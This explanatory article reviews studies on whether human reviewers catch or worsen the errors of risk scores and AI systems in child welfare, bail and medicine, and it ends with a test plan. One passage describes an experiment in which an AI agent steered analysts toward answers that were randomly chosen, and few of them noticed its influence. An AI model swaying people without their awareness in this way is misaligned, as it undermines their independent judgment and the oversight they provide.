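A fault in a risk-scoring tool used in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, gave researchers a rare chance to see whether staff catch a tool's errors in real work. In August 2016 the county began showing its child-welfare hotline staff a risk score from 1 to 20 for most reported families. The score was based on public records and estimated how likely a child was to be removed from home or reported again. Staff decided whether to "screen in" each report, which meant sending someone to investigate. They needed a supervisor's approval not to screen in families with the highest estimated risk of having a child removed.

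Some database queries wrongly returned zeros, so the calculation left out parts of some families' histories. Most scores were still correct or nearly correct, but some were very wrong. In *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova (2020) recalculated the scores and compared them with those the staff had seen. The table covers families whose displayed score was between 11 and 15.

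| | Displayed score was too low | Displayed score was correct or too high |
|---|---|---|
| **Staff sent an investigator** | Almost 60 percent | About 30 percent |
| **After investigating, the county offered services** | More than half | 15 percent |

If the staff had followed the score, they would have investigated both groups equally often. They were less successful at correcting scores that were too high. They investigated 66 percent of all families flagged for mandatory investigation and 57 percent of those flagged by mistake.

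The staff had good sources besides the score. They had heard the call and could look up the family's records, which still showed the correct history. They had also learned to make these decisions before the tool existed, and De-Arteaga and colleagues ask whether people hired later would do as well. The tool showed no reasons for its scores. This lack of explanation may have hidden the fault, but it may also have encouraged staff to read the original records.

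The study does not show that anyone noticed the fault. Staff may have paid little attention to the score in these cases and reached a sensible decision from the call and the records, though that would have protected the children just as well. The recalculated score is also only a prediction, so a decision that agrees with it may still be wrong. Because the study looked back at past decisions, De-Arteaga and colleagues could not vary the staff's training or access to records to find out which helped. The study is good evidence that people can catch errors when they have independent information, but it does not measure how many good decisions they spoiled.

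### Judges who override risk scores

In *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion*, Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2023) measured both effects together and found much less favorable results. They studied 37,855 bail cases before 62 judges in a large city in the mid-Atlantic United States. An algorithm estimated whether each defendant would miss a court date or be arrested again before trial, and recommended release or detention. The judges overrode it in 18 percent of cases.

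A judge who releases fewer people will see less misconduct regardless of her skill. Angelova and colleagues therefore compared each judge with how the algorithm would have done if it had released the same share of defendants. On average, misconduct was 2.4 percentage points, or about 15 percent, higher under the judges. Ninety percent of the judges did worse than the algorithm, and nearly 70 percent made overrides that were no better than random.

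The other 10 percent did better than the algorithm. They had about as much experience as their colleagues but were much less likely to have worked in law enforcement. In a survey, they gave more weight to defendants' mental health, drug use and finances, while the weaker judges gave more weight to demographic factors such as race. The weaker judges also detained more low-risk defendants after hearing a case in which another defendant had been arrested for a serious violent crime while on release. The extra detentions did not detectably reduce misconduct.

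The judges had less chance than the hotline staff to learn anything new. They usually decided from a written report before the hearing, which lasted less than five minutes, and they typically asked the defendant no questions. The report did include facts that the algorithm ignored, but most judges used this extra information badly.

A randomised trial in Dane County, Wisconsin, seems to contradict this. In *Does AI help humans make better decisions?*, Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues (2024) analysed 1,891 cases in which the judge was randomly either shown or not shown a risk assessment. The judge departed from the assessment's recommendation in about 30 percent of these cases. Seeing the assessment did not significantly improve the judge's decisions, but always following it would have made them worse, mainly by imposing cash bail on people who would have stayed out of trouble without bail.

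The two studies partly measure different things. Ben-Michael and colleagues tested the software's recommendations unchanged, and these were harsher than the judge's decisions. Angelova and colleagues held the release rate equal, which removed any such difference in harshness. A person can therefore beat software that is too strict without being any better at telling one case from another. If reviewers only correct for strictness, an organisation can get the same benefit more cheaply by changing the software's cutoff.

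### What experiments find on average

Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024), in *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?*, pooled 370 results from 106 experiments published between 2020 and mid-2023. They measured differences in standard deviations to combine tasks scored in different ways. People with AI did 0.64 standard deviations better than people alone, but 0.23 worse than people alone or AI alone, whichever was better.

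The result depended heavily on whether the people or the AI performed better alone. Combining them produced a gain of 0.46 over the people alone when the people were better, but a loss of 0.54 compared with the AI alone when the AI was better. One group of researchers found both patterns with the same experimental design.

| | AI alone | People alone | People with AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Spotting fake hotel reviews** | 73% correct | 55% correct | 69% correct |
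| **Identifying birds in pictures** | 73% correct | 81% correct | 90% correct |

Vaccaro and colleagues suspect that people who are good at a task are also good at judging when to trust the AI. This fits the figures, although they did not test it directly.

The same researchers have since repeated their review for generative AI. *AutoAnalysis* (2026) uses AI agents to find and analyse new studies, and by October 2026 it covered 420 papers, almost none of them in the earlier review. People with AI again did better than people alone, by 0.53, but worse than the better of people alone and AI alone, by 0.35. The second figure comes from only 171 of the 1,955 results, because few experiments tested the AI alone. Combinations did better when people and AI handled different parts of the task, although this may reflect other features of those experiments.

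A company that wants to know whether AI helps its staff should compare their work with and without it. A company deciding whether to keep a reviewer should compare the reviewer's final decisions with the software's own. The average results of this second comparison are discouraging, but individual results varied so much that the averages are a poor guide to any particular office. Most of the earlier experiments also asked people to choose from a fixed set of answers, which left them little room to discover a new fact or improvise a remedy.

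### Newer trials in social work and medicine

Grimon and Mills (2025), in *Better Together?*, tested a risk score in real child-protection decisions in Colorado. Teams of about five social workers met to decide which reports to investigate. The trial covered 4,681 children, and the teams could see the score only for randomly chosen households. Where they could see it, children later had 21 percent fewer hospital admissions for injuries, although the teams investigated no more families than before. The reduction in a wider index of harm was modest, and chance alone would produce one at least as large about 5 percent of the time.

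The teams did not simply investigate the families with the highest scores. The tool summarised a family's history but did not include the new report, which someone read aloud at the meeting, so the teams always had information that the tool lacked. When they had the score, they talked more about who had custody and what had recently changed.

The law did not allow a trial of the tool on its own, so Grimon and Mills estimated how it would have performed. They favored the tool by assuming that no child would have suffered if it had cancelled an investigation that people had ordered. Under realistic assumptions about how much an investigation helps, people with the tool still did slightly better than the tool alone, though the difference could be due to chance. This is encouraging, but the tool was a fairly simple statistical model that its designers had deliberately limited.

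Human reviewers have done less well in medical trials of language models. *Perspectives on the Limits and Clinical Alignment of Medical AI* reports a 2024 trial in which 50 physicians diagnosed written cases. Those with a language model scored 76 percent and those without it scored 74 percent, while the model alone scored 16 points higher than the physicians without it. *AI Consilium* (2026) describes a newer trial by Everett and colleagues in which AI clearly helped physicians, whether they saw its opinion before or after forming their own. However, the physicians with AI still did not clearly do better than the AI alone.

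*Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (Chanda, Wies and colleagues, 2026) gives enough detail to calculate a catch rate and a spoiling rate. Forty-six physicians, nearly all practising dermatologists or trainees, answered questions about skin disease. They then saw an answer and sources from CORA, a system built on the language model Llama 4 Scout, and could change their own answers. They made 736 decisions.

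| | CORA was right (644) | CORA was wrong (92) |
|---|---|---|
| **Physician's final answer was right** | 577 | 31 |
| **Physician's final answer was wrong** | 67 | 61 |

With CORA's help, the physicians improved from 70.8 percent correct to 82.6 percent, but CORA alone was right 87.5 percent of the time. The physicians caught 34 percent of its errors and rejected 10 percent of its correct answers, mostly by keeping a wrong answer of their own. If they had done so at the same rates with a system that was right 93 percent of the time, involving them would have lowered accuracy by about 7 percentage points instead of about 5. They might have trusted a better system more, though, and they had no patient to question in the study.

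When a physician was right and CORA was wrong, the physician kept the right answer in 23 of 25 cases if none of the sources seemed to support CORA, but in only 8 of 23 if one did. An organisation that adds citations to help its reviewers should therefore check whether the citations also make wrong answers more convincing.

Evidence from working clinics is mixed. In Kenya, physicians audited 1,469 records from clinics that used a language model in 2024. *Safety of a large language model-based clinical decision support system* reports that the model made harmful recommendations in 115 cases and that 67 of these ended up in the final notes, so the clinicians kept out about 42 percent. The model also helped remove every risk from the clinicians' own first notes in 118 cases. A later trial with 9,691 patients, described in *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care*,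 found no significant difference in treatment failures, which occurred in about 2 percent of cases whether or not clinicians had the model.

Cardiologists did better in a randomised trial of the medical language model AMIE. They reported significant invented details in 6.5 percent of its responses. *A large language model for complex cardiology care* reports that they usually noticed these details, and that their assessments contained fewer errors overall with AMIE than without it. Neither this trial nor the Kenyan one tested the AI acting alone, so although they show that AI can be safe with a person present, they do not show whether the person made it safe.

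### Outcomes that nobody sees

Some decisions prevent us from getting the evidence needed to judge them. If a judge detains a defendant, nobody can learn whether that person would have come to court if released. If a bank blocks a payment and the customer never complains, the bank may not find out whether the payment was fraudulent.

It can be impossible to tell whether overrides help, because no one sees how detained defendants would have behaved if released. Angelova and colleagues first assumed that all of them would have behaved well, then that all would have misbehaved. Across these two extremes, the share of judges who did worse than the algorithm could be anything from 0 to 98 percent. The researchers got a useful answer only because the court assigned cases to judges almost at random, so each judge saw similar defendants. Some judges released nearly everyone below a certain risk score.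 Their defendants' behaviour showed roughly how everyone below that score would have behaved, including those whom stricter judges had detained. Where no judge had released everyone, the researchers extrapolated from the judges who had come closest.

Most organisations don't have 62 reviewers and tens of thousands of cases, but they have simpler options. They can use records that cover everyone, as Grimon and Mills did with hospital admissions, which included children nobody had investigated. They can randomly vary whether a reviewer sees the software's recommendation, as in Dane County, and compare the results. If mistakes do little harm, they can also let some cases through. The bank could release one in fifty blocked payments under $20, refund any that prove fraudulent, and learn how often its blocks are right.

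Comparing results before and after a change is easier but much less reliable. *Man and machine* (2026) cites a review of 22 observational studies of risk assessment in criminal justice, more than half of which had a serious risk of bias.

### Disasters too rare to count

Average accuracy can miss the main reason for keeping a person, which is to stop rare but severe failures. Suppose that once in every 100,000 decisions, the reviewers in the earlier example stop a failure that would do as much harm as 1,000 ordinary errors. On average, this is equivalent to preventing 100 ordinary errors in every 10,000 decisions, which turns their net loss of 14 into a gain of 86. But a test with 10,000 decisions has only about a one in ten chance of including such a failure, so it would usually lead managers to remove reviewers who were worth keeping.

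However, anyone can justify a reviewer by imagining a large enough disaster. Managers should ask for evidence that such failures happen, like past incidents and near misses, and that the reviewer would have time to stop them. They should also consider the disasters that reviewers might cause.

Small tests give little assurance about rare failures. If reviewers catch all 300 errors in a test, they could still be missing up to about 1 percent of similar errors. Ruling out a miss rate of one in 10,000 would take about 30,000 test errors with no misses.

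Testing difficult cases separately is more practical. *Indirect Influences of Artificial Intelligence Advice on Complex Sepsis Treatment Decisions* (2026) tested physicians only on complex cases, because its model gave good advice overall but did worse on those. The study hid the model's advice in one case for each physician to see how they decided without it. A benefits agency could do the same with claimants who have several jobs or have recently moved abroad.

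### Who benefits from discretion

Suppose a benefits agency serves two groups of equal size, and its software makes the same number of mistakes with each. Reviewers catch 80 percent of the mistakes in one group and 40 percent in the other. The average catch rate of 60 percent doesn't show that people in the second group are three times as likely to have a mistake go uncorrected.

Human discretion can widen racial gaps even when the software treats people alike. Albright (2023) found that recommendations for lenient bail widened the gap between Black and White defendants with identical risk scores, because some decision-makers followed the recommendations more than others. In Colorado, by contrast, Grimon and Mills estimated that relying on the tool alone would have led to investigations of more Hispanic and low-income families than people investigated. The tool also seems to have led people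 to investigate fewer low-risk Black children, although Black children made up only about 4 percent of the sample.

An agency should therefore calculate the catch rate and the spoiling rate for each group. Counting overrides is not enough, since one group may receive more overrides because the software makes more mistakes about it.

### A test plan

An organisation can combine planted errors, independent reviews and an audit of real decisions:

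1. Decide what counts as a correct decision and how much each kind of mistake costs.
2. For every case, save the software's decision, the reviewer's decision and the reviewer's reason.
3. Mix planted errors into the normal work.
4. Have a second person decide a sample of cases without seeing the earlier decisions.
5. Check overrides and non-overrides, and calculate the net benefit.
6. Repeat the test whenever the software or the reviewers' work changes significantly.

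An organisation can measure reviewers' catch rate directly by planting errors, because it knows the right answers. It must use invented cases or stop the decisions before they affect anyone. Twenty planted errors are too few, because if reviewers catch 12, the true rate could be between about 36 and 81 percent. If they catch 60 of 100, the range narrows to about 50 to 70 percent. Adding 100 errors to 10,000 decisions would raise the error rate from 3 to about 4 percent, which should not change reviewers' behaviour much. The organisation should also include correct decisions that look suspicious, to see whether reviewers wrongly change them, and should ask outsiders, such as claimants who have had trouble with the system, to suggest some of the errors.

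A test should include errors in both directions. In *Why do experts miss AI's errors?*, Goulas, Megalokonomou and Sotirakopoulos (2026) gave teachers student work with a deliberately wrong mark, labelled as coming from either an AI or a person. The Educator's *AI-generated grades less likely to be challenged by teachers* reports that after the 1,300 teachers made their corrections, the unfairness remaining in harsh marks was 22 percent larger when the marks were labelled as AI. The label made no significant difference with lenient marks, so a test that used only lenient errors would have missed the problem.

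Some tests should make the whole system fail, because reviewers may catch a single error but not notice that the software has become unreliable. Neely (2026), in *A human in the loop is not a control*, describes an experiment in which 48 physicians classified heart sounds with an AI whose accuracy fell in steps from 90 percent to zero. Only 12.5 percent mentioned without prompting that it had got worse. Those who had to form their own view before seeing the AI's answer, a common remedy for automation bias, did worse in the final stage than the others, with 52 percent correct against 65. This was a small laboratory study, but it is a good reason to test a remedy before relying on it.

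The second reviewer should not see what the software or the first reviewer decided, because even experts are easily swayed. In *Who's Aligned to Whom?*, Herdagdelen, Joren and Tamkin had 50 data analysts work with an AI agent on questions with two defensible answers. A coin flip determined which answer the agent favoured, and the analysts chose that answer 86 percent of the time. Afterwards, only 15 percent mentioned the agent when explaining their choices. An organisation can use the same method to measure how often its reviewers defer when no answer is clearly right.

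Independent opinions are also more useful when combined. The Max Planck Society's *Human–AI collectives make the most accurate medical diagnoses* describes a study of more than 40,000 diagnoses in which combined answers from people and AI systems were more accurate than answers from either alone, because the two tended to make different mistakes. The second reviewer needs more time than the first and permission to contact the claimant. Otherwise the reviewers may agree only because the file they both read is missing a fact. If they disagree, a third person can decide.

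Auditing the overrides is enough to show whether they do more good than harm, but it cannot find the errors that reviewers missed. In the first example, reviewers overturned 374 decisions and left 9,626 alone, of which 120 were wrong. Suppose the agency checks all 374 overrides and a random 1,000 of the other decisions. It will probably find about 12 missed errors in the sample. Allowing for chance, 12 errors would suggest that reviewers missed roughly 60 to 200 in total and so caught about 47 to 75 percent of all errors, which is an imprecise estimate but far better than assuming they missed none.

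The same audit cannot easily identify the best reviewers. If ten people made the 374 overrides, they made about 37 each on average. A reviewer who was right in 18 of 37 might have a long-run accuracy anywhere from a third to two thirds. Comparing overrides by reason is more promising, because the agency can combine cases from all ten reviewers.

| Reason for the override | Overrides | Right | Wrong | Net effect |
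|---|---|---|---|---|
| **The claimant or employer supplied a new fact** | 150 | 130 | 20 | +110 |
| **The reviewer read the same file differently** | 224 | 50 | 174 | −124 |
| **Total** | 374 | 180 | 194 | −14 |

With these invented figures, the agency should keep its reviewers and let them override the software when they have learned something new, but require a second opinion when they have only reread the file. It should then test the new rule on the next month's cases, since a pattern in one set of overrides may be partly due to chance.
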